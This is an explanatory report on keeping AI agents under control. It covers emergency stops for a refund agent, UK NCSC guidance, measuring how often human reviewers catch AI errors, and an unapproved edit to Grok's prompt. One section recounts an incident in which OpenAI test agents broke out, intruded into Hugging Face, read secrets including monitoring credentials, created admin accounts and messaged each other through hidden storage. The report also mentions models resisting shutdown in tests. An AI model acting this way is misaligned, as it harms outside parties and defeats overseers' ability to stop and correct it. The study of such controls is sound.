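The refund agent handles about 417 requests an hour around the clock, so several copies of it run at once. Stopping one copy leaves the others working. Many companies also use software that restarts a program after a crash, and it may restart a copy that the operator stopped on purpose. The operator has to switch off automatic restarts too.

A sudden stop can leave a case half finished. If the agent has sent a refund but hasn't recorded it yet, the next copy of the agent to open the case may pay the customer again. Engineers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference number and having the payment tool reject any number it has already processed.

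Revoking the agent's credentials stops it from paying anyone, though it can still write decisions. How soon this takes effect depends on the payment tool. If the tool checks every payment with a central server, the agent loses access at once. Many systems instead issue a token, a digital pass with an expiry time, and check only whether it has expired. After revocation, the agent could decide up to 417 more requests with a one-hour token, or about 35 with a five-minute token.

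If nobody knows which accounts the agent can use, cutting its network access is safer because it blocks all of them. But if the agent sends its logs over the same connection, the company also loses the record of what it does next. A company that rents its model can also cut the connection between its own software and the provider's servers. Without answers from the model, the agent can't choose its next step, but payments already in the queue still go out.

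Alex Goryachev points out that a company that builds agents on another firm's model has authority to shut down only its own integration, so it should settle the provider's responsibilities before signing a contract. Those might include a phone number that someone answers at night and a promise to warn customers before withdrawing a model. Only the provider can stop the model for everybody. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain that ability.

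Powering down the machines works even if the software no longer responds to commands. But it also stops everything else running on them and erases their working memory, which investigators may need. Cutting power to equipment that moves isn't always safe, since a robotaxi that loses power at an intersection becomes an obstacle.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions. Formal guidance will replace this provisional advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

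The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent as soon as somebody detects or reports an incident. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, besides ending the AI process, operators may also need to quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. The NCSC is therefore asking for several of the stops in the table to work together, because each leaves something running that another can stop.

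Much of the advice is about preparations that make a stop possible. Each agent should have its own identity. If the refund agent shared a login with the company's returns website, revoking that login would take down the website too, so an operator might hesitate to revoke it. Credentials should cover only the agent's task and expire as soon as is practical. The NCSC also recommends naming the people responsible for higher-risk agents and protecting logs from alteration so that investigators can trust the logs.

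Outsiders may notice a problem before the company does, so the NCSC advises making an agent's activity easy for other organisations to trace. A bank that sees hundreds of odd refunds should be able to tell where they come from and reach somebody who can stop them.

Earlier in the year, the NCSC had advised teams to work out before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx said in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone has to be able to stop the agent "without a meeting". His company sells security products, but the point is sound, because at 417 requests an hour a half-hour meeting would allow about 208 more decisions.

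The NCSC also suggests running experiments during office hours at first, when more people are watching, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have been shown to work. A refund agent that works around the clock makes more than half its decisions outside office hours. If the only people who can stop it work from nine to five, a fault that begins at six in the evening could affect about 6,250 requests before anyone can act.

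### From the alert to the restart

Suppose someone changes a setting by mistake, and the agent starts refunding the whole order when a customer has returned only one item. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the mistake affects every request and the agent pays them all. The company has to detect the fault, decide to stop the agent, stop it, confirm that it has stopped, find out what it did, repair the damage and resume.

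An alert appears after two hours. The manager on duty takes 30 minutes to decide, and the stop takes another ten minutes to take effect. The number of affected cases is the hourly rate multiplied by the total delay:

416.7 × (2 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 1,111

About 833 of these cases occur before the alert, 208 while the manager is deciding and 69 while the stop is taking effect. A switch that worked in one minute instead of ten would spare about 63 customers. An alert after half an hour instead of two hours would spare 625, about ten times as many, so a company worried about runaway agents would gain more here from better alarms than from a better switch.

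The right alarm depends on the fault. In this case, the total paid out per hour would jump almost at once, so software could detect the change within minutes, while complaints would reveal it much later, if at all. If the agent instead refused everybody, the same total would drop.

The manager hesitates because stopping for a false alarm also costs money. Suppose an hour's stop delays 417 refunds and costs the company €1 per refund in extra messages and annoyed customers. If the fault is real, leaving the system running costs an average of €30 per refund. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is more than €1/€30, or about 3%. The manager doesn't need to be convinced that something is wrong, and writing this into a rule beforehand could cut the 30 minutes to five. The calculation is different for systems that people can't do without for an hour, such as an alarm in intensive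 care.

To confirm the stop, the company should check the system's output, since the panel may show only that a command was sent, as at Three Mile Island. The bank's record of new payment orders is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the panel or the agent. The team could also submit a test request and check that nothing happens. The team needs a list of every place where the agent runs, including test systems that someone once connected to real accounts.

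Next, the company has to establish what the agent did. The search should go back to the moment the setting changed, which may be long before the first suspicious payment. It should also cover more than payments, because the agent may have emailed customers to confirm the amounts, updated their files and told the warehouse that whole orders were coming back. If the logs record which settings were active for each decision, the team can find the affected cases with a single search. Otherwise, someone has to compare payments with returned items one by one.

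The longer the company holds payments before sending them to the bank, the more it can cancel. If 40% of the 1,111 payments are still pending, it can cancel 444 and must try to recover 667. The agent takes about 64 minutes to make 444 decisions, so this case corresponds to a hold of just over an hour. A three-hour hold would outlast the whole response, so the company could cancel every payment. Customers would get their refunds three hours later, a delay most would barely notice.

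A hold helps only if the operator freezes the queue when stopping the agent. The payment software is a separate program, so it keeps releasing payments as their one-hour holds end. If nobody freezes the queue for another 30 minutes, 208 more payments go out and only 236 remain to cancel. The stop button should therefore freeze the queue as well as stop the agent.

Recovering the other 667 overpayments will be slow. At €30 each, they come to about €20,000. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each one and write to the customer, the job takes 111 hours, or three days for the company's six reviewers, who would have no time for flagged cases during those days. Some customers will have spent the money, and others won't reply. The company might do better to write off the smallest sums and start with the largest. It also has to correct the customers' files and the warehouse's list, or the agent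 will act on wrong information when it restarts.

Before resuming, the company needs to know the cause and test the correction. After a full day's stop, it also has a backlog of 10,000 requests. If the agent can handle at most 600 an hour while 417 new ones arrive, it clears 183 old ones an hour and needs about 55 hours to catch up. Managers will want to run it at full speed from the first minute, when they know least about whether the correction works. It would be safer to resume with a small share of requests and a longer hold on payments, even though this makes the backlog last longer.

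### Detection and containment at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company detected and contained them, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call responders advise that the test need not stop |
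| July 5 | After an outage, staff find signs that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises a new alert |
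| July 19, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the active test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks new runs of the test, links the activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work with the model family responsible has stopped |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Staff find one more version from the same family and shut it down |

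The first alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the July attack, which involved later runs. But the responders had found the source of the activity and decided to let it continue, and a faster off switch would not have changed that decision.

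OpenAI went further in its July 5 response, removing the agents' access, rebuilding the service and fixing the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing two days later, and agents reached the internet within about a day. OpenAI had repaired the service before the leaders in charge of incident response understood that the agents were exchanging messages on it.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on July 20, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. A clear label on the agents' traffic might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI a week earlier, which supports the NCSC's advice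 on making agents traceable.

On July 19, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account. Ending the runs did not remove the account, which staff deleted more than seven hours later. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. Such leftovers can be dangerous because later agents may use them. In one July 19 run, agents regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

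Confirming that every version had stopped took longest. Staff reported on July 23 that all work with the model family had ended, but six days later they found another version still running. It was receiving little traffic, which may explain why they had overlooked it. A laboratory that trains many versions of a model needs a complete list of them to know that it has stopped them all.

OpenAI is now setting severity levels at which staff must escalate a problem, and it plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity and who approves restarting it. These dates and times come from OpenAI. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to validate key findings, but because OpenAI was investigating itself, it could still decide which delays to explain.

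### What a stop cannot reach

Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can remove the original file and stop its own service, but it can't recall the copies. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* argues that a kill switch therefore relies on a central point of control that doesn't exist. The objection is weaker when a provider keeps its weights private, because it can still withdraw the model from every customer unless somebody has stolen a copy.

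Withdrawing a model can also fail to stop an agent because of the customer's own software. Many companies set their router to use a backup model when the usual one doesn't respond, which is useful during an ordinary outage. If the refund company's provider withdrew a dangerous model, the router might switch to another within seconds, and the agent would carry on with the same instructions, tools and permission to pay. If the fault is in the instructions or the payment tool, the backup model will probably repeat it, and the settings team may never have tested that model on refunds. An emergency stop should therefore switch off the router too.

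Stopping a system may disrupt other services that depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that shutdown orders raise continuity concerns for businesses that use the models. At the refund company, six reviewers can decide 540 cases a day, about one in 20 of the requests that arrive. The company could give them the urgent cases and tell other customers to expect a delay. It could also have a simple program without a model pay small refunds once the warehouse has scanned the returned item. Without such arrangements, managers will be reluctant to stop the agent and will take longer to decide.

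An outsider might attack the switch to halt the business, and an attacker who is already misusing the agent will want to disable it. OpenAI's report advises organisations to assume that models may also attack the systems that control them. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks its controllers out. It rightly treats the scene, as a picture of a national catastrophe, as science fiction. But a company can't assume that its controls are out of an agent's reach, because the secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In simulated tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

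Engineers can reduce the danger of a disabled switch by making the agent's authority expire unless somebody renews it. The payment tool might accept orders only if a separate control server has renewed its permission in the past five minutes. If an attacker destroys the control server, payments stop automatically. But this also lets an attacker halt refunds just by knocking out that server, and an ordinary breakdown there has the same effect. That risk is acceptable for payments, which can wait. If stopping the system could itself kill people, as with a hospital alarm or a power grid, it should instead fall back to a simpler mode that staff can run without AI.

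### Local, rehearsed stops

Harm can be done before anybody notices, copies of the model can exist elsewhere, and a capable system might get around the switch. These limits may well make stops useless against a model that has spread across thousands of independent machines, and a button at the developer's headquarters would then offer false comfort.

The refund company has an easier problem because it only has to stop payments from its own account, not every copy of the model. Its bank and its payment tool can block those payments whatever the model produces, and copies running elsewhere can't spend the company's money. A local stop like this works best for actions that pass through a point the company controls, such as payments or deliveries. It works less well for bad advice, because the customer has already read it.

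Such a stop is reliable only if people have practised it. The company could hold a drill every three months, at a quiet hour, without warning the duty staff. Somebody would announce a made-up fault, and an observer would record when the staff noticed, who made the decision, when the last payment left and how long it took to list the affected cases. The drill should include the restart, and it should use the real switch for a few minutes, because a rehearsal on paper can't reveal that a token stays valid for an hour or that the only person with the right password is on holiday.

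Suppose the company uses what it learns to get an alert in 30 minutes, a decision five minutes later and a stop one minute after that. The agent then handles about 250 requests before it stops, instead of 1,111. Since the company holds each payment for 64 minutes, the money for all 250 is still in its account. If the staff freeze the queue when the agent stops, they can cancel every payment and have no money to recover.

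## Measuring whether the people at the panel catch errors

The refund company can use a drill to measure how fast its staff stop a faulty agent. On an ordinary day, though, its protection depends on six reviewers working through the flagged cases. Every estimate of their value so far has been based on the assumption that they catch 70% of the wrong decisions they see and overturn 5% of the sound ones, and the company has to find out whether that is true.

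### What to measure

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To estimate that reduction, the company needs the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and the wrong-reversal rate, the share of sound decisions that they overturn. It also needs to know how long reviewers take to act, and whether reviewers and agent together do better than either alone.

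A late correction may achieve nothing. Suppose six of the day's 42 corrections come after the money has left or the customer has thrown the goods away. The reviewers have then corrected 36 of the 60 errors in their queue in time, or 60%, although the log shows 70%.

Of the 500 flagged cases, the agent alone gets 60 wrong, and review reduces this to 40. The reviewers should also decide 500 similar cases without seeing the agent's answer. If they get 50 wrong, reviewers and agent together do better than either alone. If they get only 30 wrong, seeing the agent's answer makes them worse, and the company should hide it.

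A higher catch rate isn't always an improvement, because reviewers can raise it simply by being more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, separates skill from suspicion:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the catch rate, F is the wrong-reversal rate, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. When H is 70% and F is 5%, d' is about 2.2. If a manager urges the reviewers to be stricter and their skill stays the same, they might catch 90% of the errors but overturn 19% of the sound decisions. They would then correct 54 errors and introduce about 82, leaving 128 wrong decisions a day instead of 80.

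Published figures need careful reading because researchers use the same words differently. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, a "hit" is a wrong recommendation that the overseer rejects. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), it is a correct recommendation that a person accepts after first disagreeing with it. *Beyond Accuracy* also records whether the overseer names the fault, since a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by luck. The refund company could do the same by asking reviewers to give a reason for each reversal.

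### Why the override rate proves little

Most panels already count how often reviewers overrule the system, but managers can't use this rate to tell whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 requests and the system got 100 of them wrong. Someone who reversed every hundredth decision without reading it would have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer, but would correct only about one error and introduce about 99.

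The same problem arises in the flagged queue. The table compares the company's reviewers with people who reverse the same number of cases at random.

| | Reviewers who read the cases | People who reverse cases at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reversed | 64 of 500 | 64 of 500 |
| Override rate | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Errors caught | 42 of 60 | About 8 of 60 |
| Sound decisions overturned | 22 of 440 | About 56 of 440 |
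| Wrong decisions left that day | 80 | About 148 |

A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If it falls from 12.8% to 4% in a month, the agent may have improved, the reviewers may have stopped reading, or a longer override form may be discouraging them from overriding.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

Researchers can measure catch rates more directly by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

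The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

The 14 points are an average over six cases, only three of which came with bad advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the bad advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. The trial was small and used written cases, and half of the advice was wrong, far more than a company would tolerate. Still, the physicians did not do well at catching errors, even though they had just taken a course on checking AI output.

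*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the same group, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light may have made them more attentive, but it also gave them a second opinion, and the trial can't separate these effects. The light also wouldn't help much with an error that all three rating models shared.

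Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 skin-disease questions each, first alone and then with an AI assistant that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

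These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support for another one. But the difference is large, and other kinds of explanation have also failed to protect people from AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

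How bad such results look depends on what the researchers divide by. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. In 12 of them, a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. That is 0.2% of all the diagnoses, but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong and this could have happened. A refund company that reported its misses as a share of all requests could likewise make poor reviewers look good.

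### Overseers of discriminatory advice

Some errors don't show in any single case. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for pay and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The inputs to the "generic" model included gender and nationality, which the researchers left out of the "fair" model.

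In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair model and a third saw grades from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with a model whether it took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

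The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and against Italians. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about equally in all three groups.

The participants did not follow the advice blindly. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. A manager who looked only at the override rate would have thought they were judging independently, but the model's bias still affected whom they chose.

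The experiment involved small sums and strangers on a screen, so real employers may behave differently. Thirteen of the professionals discussed their reasons in interviews afterwards. They tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted feedback on their results and guidance on when to override. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving overseers this feedback and guidance, having them justify overrides, and monitoring the outcomes for bias.

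At the refund company, this means comparing refusal rates after review for claims with similar evidence, for instance between customers who write fluent English and those who don't. The reviewers may be widening any gap without knowing it.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions, while tasks in which they created something tended to show gains. Combinations also did well where people alone were better than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it.

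Those experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before most work on modern language models. Later medical trials mostly fit the pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, although the model scored well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. They still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

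The skin-disease study found a similar result. On the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues report enough detail, the assistant was correct about 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. The two figures cover slightly different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

Written cases favour the AI because somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. A physician who examines a patient, or a reviewer who phones a courier, can find out facts that aren't in the file. The results also don't justify dropping review whenever a company's agent is more accurate than its staff, because reviewers who are worse on average may still correct the agent on one type of case. A good routing rule sends them that type.

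Better agents may also make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is good, and concludes from an experiment with recruiters that people and AI together may get the best results when the AI is weaker. A company should therefore measure the catch rate again after each major improvement to its agent.

### When people did correct the machine

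In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, using a software tool that gives each report a risk score. For some time, a fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs and show wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the staff's decisions with the scores the tool should have shown. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

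The call screeners had advantages that many overseers lack. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with something they already knew. They were experienced at screening calls, and making the final decision was part of their job. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could consult conventional diagnostic resources, but they knew nothing about the patient beyond the written case. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment saw the same few characteristics as the model and never learned whether their choices had been good.

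Like the hotline staff, the physicians who found no support for the assistant's answer in its citations had a visible reason to doubt it, and they resisted 92% of the wrong advice. Independent evidence is the most plausible common factor, though these studies differ in too many ways to prove that it made the difference. A company can provide such evidence, for example by giving the refund reviewers access to the courier's own tracking page.

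The hotline study has limits too. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool would normally have calculated, which isn't the same as misjudging the danger to a child. The staff also missed some of the wrong scores.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

A reviewer's catch rate may fall over the years if she rarely decides a case herself. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious spots. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

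The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports these figures and notes that changes in the patients or the season could also explain the drop, because the procedures were not assigned at random. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raised a similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

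A Norwegian trial didn't find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with such software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's before-and-after difference was significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

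A fall of about 20% in the odds of a find would be consistent with both results. After adjustment, the odds fell by 31% in Poland (95% interval: 11% to 47%). For the experienced Norwegian doctors they fell by 7% (95% interval: a 24% fall to a 12% rise). The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, it measured polyps rather than adenomas, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Loss of skill is therefore a real possibility, but nobody has established how large or how common it is.

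The refund company can check whether its reviewers' own accuracy is falling with little extra work. If each of the six reviewers decides six cases a day without seeing the agent's answer, the company collects about 750 such decisions a month. A senior colleague could then check a sample of them.

### Seeded tests

The company can't calculate a catch rate from ordinary work because it doesn't know which errors its reviewers missed. A seeded test makes this possible by placing cases with known errors among the real ones. Staff might take an old request, change the amount on the receipt and attach a decision to pay the original sum. The case then appears in a reviewer's queue like any other. Software must block the payment whatever she decides, and should notify her afterwards that it was a test.

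Since the late 1990s, airports have tested whether baggage screeners catch weapons by using a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine shows that the object was a test image. If she lets the bag through, it shows her what she missed. Supervisors can see which weapons each screener tends to overlook. The tests can disrupt the work, though. US authorities switched them off for about two years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they feared delays and panic, according to the Government Accountability Office.

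Suppose a refund reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors. Her catch rate is 70%, but with other seeds she might have caught a few more or fewer. A standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson gives a 95% interval, with p for the rate, n for the number of seeds and z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If the whole team's catch rate is in that range, the reviewers correct between 34 and 49 of the 60 errors in the flagged queue each day. Counting the 22 wrong reversals, between 73 and 88 wrong decisions remain, so review is worthwhile at either end of the range.

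The interval is too wide for ranking individuals. A colleague who catches 40 of 50 may just have been luckier. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take about 320 seeds, which is feasible for the team but slow for one person. At ten seeds a day shared among six reviewers, each reviewer needs 30 working days to see 50. Seeds measure only the catch rate. To measure wrong reversals, a second person has to re-examine the decisions that reviewers overturned and identify those that were sound.

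#### How seeds can mislead

Seeded errors can be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of crude errors, such as a wrong amount, and 40% of subtle ones, such as a forged receipt. If 60% of the seeded errors are crude but only 20% of the agent's real errors are, reviewers will catch 70% of the seeded errors and 50% of the real ones. The company can correct for this by using its random sample to estimate how common each kind of real error is, then weighting the catch rate for each kind by that share.

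Errors are also easier to find when they are common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners. Ten seeds a day would raise the share of errors in the flagged queue only from 12% to about 14%, which should make little difference. Adding 100 seeds to a queue of all 10,000 requests would double the share of errors, so the reviewers might do better during the test than usual.

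Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded test cases that reuse the same names, carry old dates or arrive every morning at nine. If they catch a reused seed more often than a new one, they have probably told each other about it. The company could also let reviewers mark cases they suspect are tests. A bonus for catching seeds would make the problem worse, because it would reward reviewers for looking for tests instead of reading the cases.

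The company can only seed errors that someone has thought of. It couldn't have planted a case with the label date recorded as the delivery date before it knew that one courier did this. It should therefore compare the seeded catch rate with how reviewers handled real errors that were found later, through appeals or the random sample. If reviewers caught 70% of the seeds but approved most of the real errors they saw, the seeds are too easy or of the wrong kind.

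### Green's case against requiring human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they do harm because people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Suppose an agency wants to use a tool that wrongly accuses some people of benefit fraud, and it answers critics by saying that an official will make every final decision. If the official can't spot the wrong accusations, the people affected are no safer, but the agency can now justify a tool it might otherwise have had to drop. It can also blame the official when something goes wrong.

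Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The institution would then have to open this case to public review and get democratic approval before adopting the tool.

Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, arguing that people should monitor AI only where human monitoring has been shown to prevent harm. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, makes the same demand. It cites an experiment in which people kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the trained physicians showed that people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

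The hotline study is a counterexample to Green's pessimism about overseers, but it doesn't undermine his proposal, since an agency with such evidence could use it to meet his standard. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), accepts that overseers are fallible and looks for institutions designed on the assumption that they will fail, with other people checking them. Gaube and colleagues also treat good oversight as a design problem. Both approaches make it more likely that oversight can work, but an agency would still have to test whether its own version does.

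A harder problem is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. Someone denied a benefit may want to explain her situation to a person who can change the decision, even if that person rarely does. A strict standard of proof could also keep out a flawed tool even when staff make worse decisions without it. Green's approach can accommodate both points if the institution states what its overseers are for and compares the tool with what it would replace. But a catch rate alone would then not be enough to decide whether to use the tool.

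An institution can show that oversight works before it uses the system by running a trial in which the agent's decisions have no effect and staff continue to decide as before. In such a trial at the refund company, reviewers would work through flagged cases and specialists would establish the right answers. If review reduces errors in the queue from 12% to 8%, the company would need about 620 cases, little more than a day's flags, for an 80% chance of a clear result. Showing that reviewers do better with the agent's answer than without it would take many more cases. If the error rates are 8% with it and 10% without, the company would need about 3,200 cases in each group for the same chance, or nearly 13 days' worth of flags in total.

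## Limiting and recording what operators can do

Even if a trial shows that reviewers catch most of an agent's errors, it can't show what happens when a reviewer takes a bribe or when someone with access to the system prompt rewrites it without approval. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain unapproved changes to its chatbot Grok twice in the first half of 2025.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

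Early in 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation there, until somebody at xAI changed its system prompt in February to shield both men from the accusation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote that the employee had expected the change to help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". His post has since disappeared, but Willison quotes it in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. If Babuschkin was right, a single employee could change what Grok told everybody about the company's owner.

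On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The new prompt included an instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic, according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reprinted. Users who asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog got long replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. A day later, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suspects that this was a side effect of the change, because the new prompt reportedly contained instructions to distrust mainstream accounts in general.

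xAI restored the old prompt and announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that anyone could inspect each change. It would add checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review. And a team on duty around the clock would respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its existing review, but didn't explain how, name the person or give details of the altered text.

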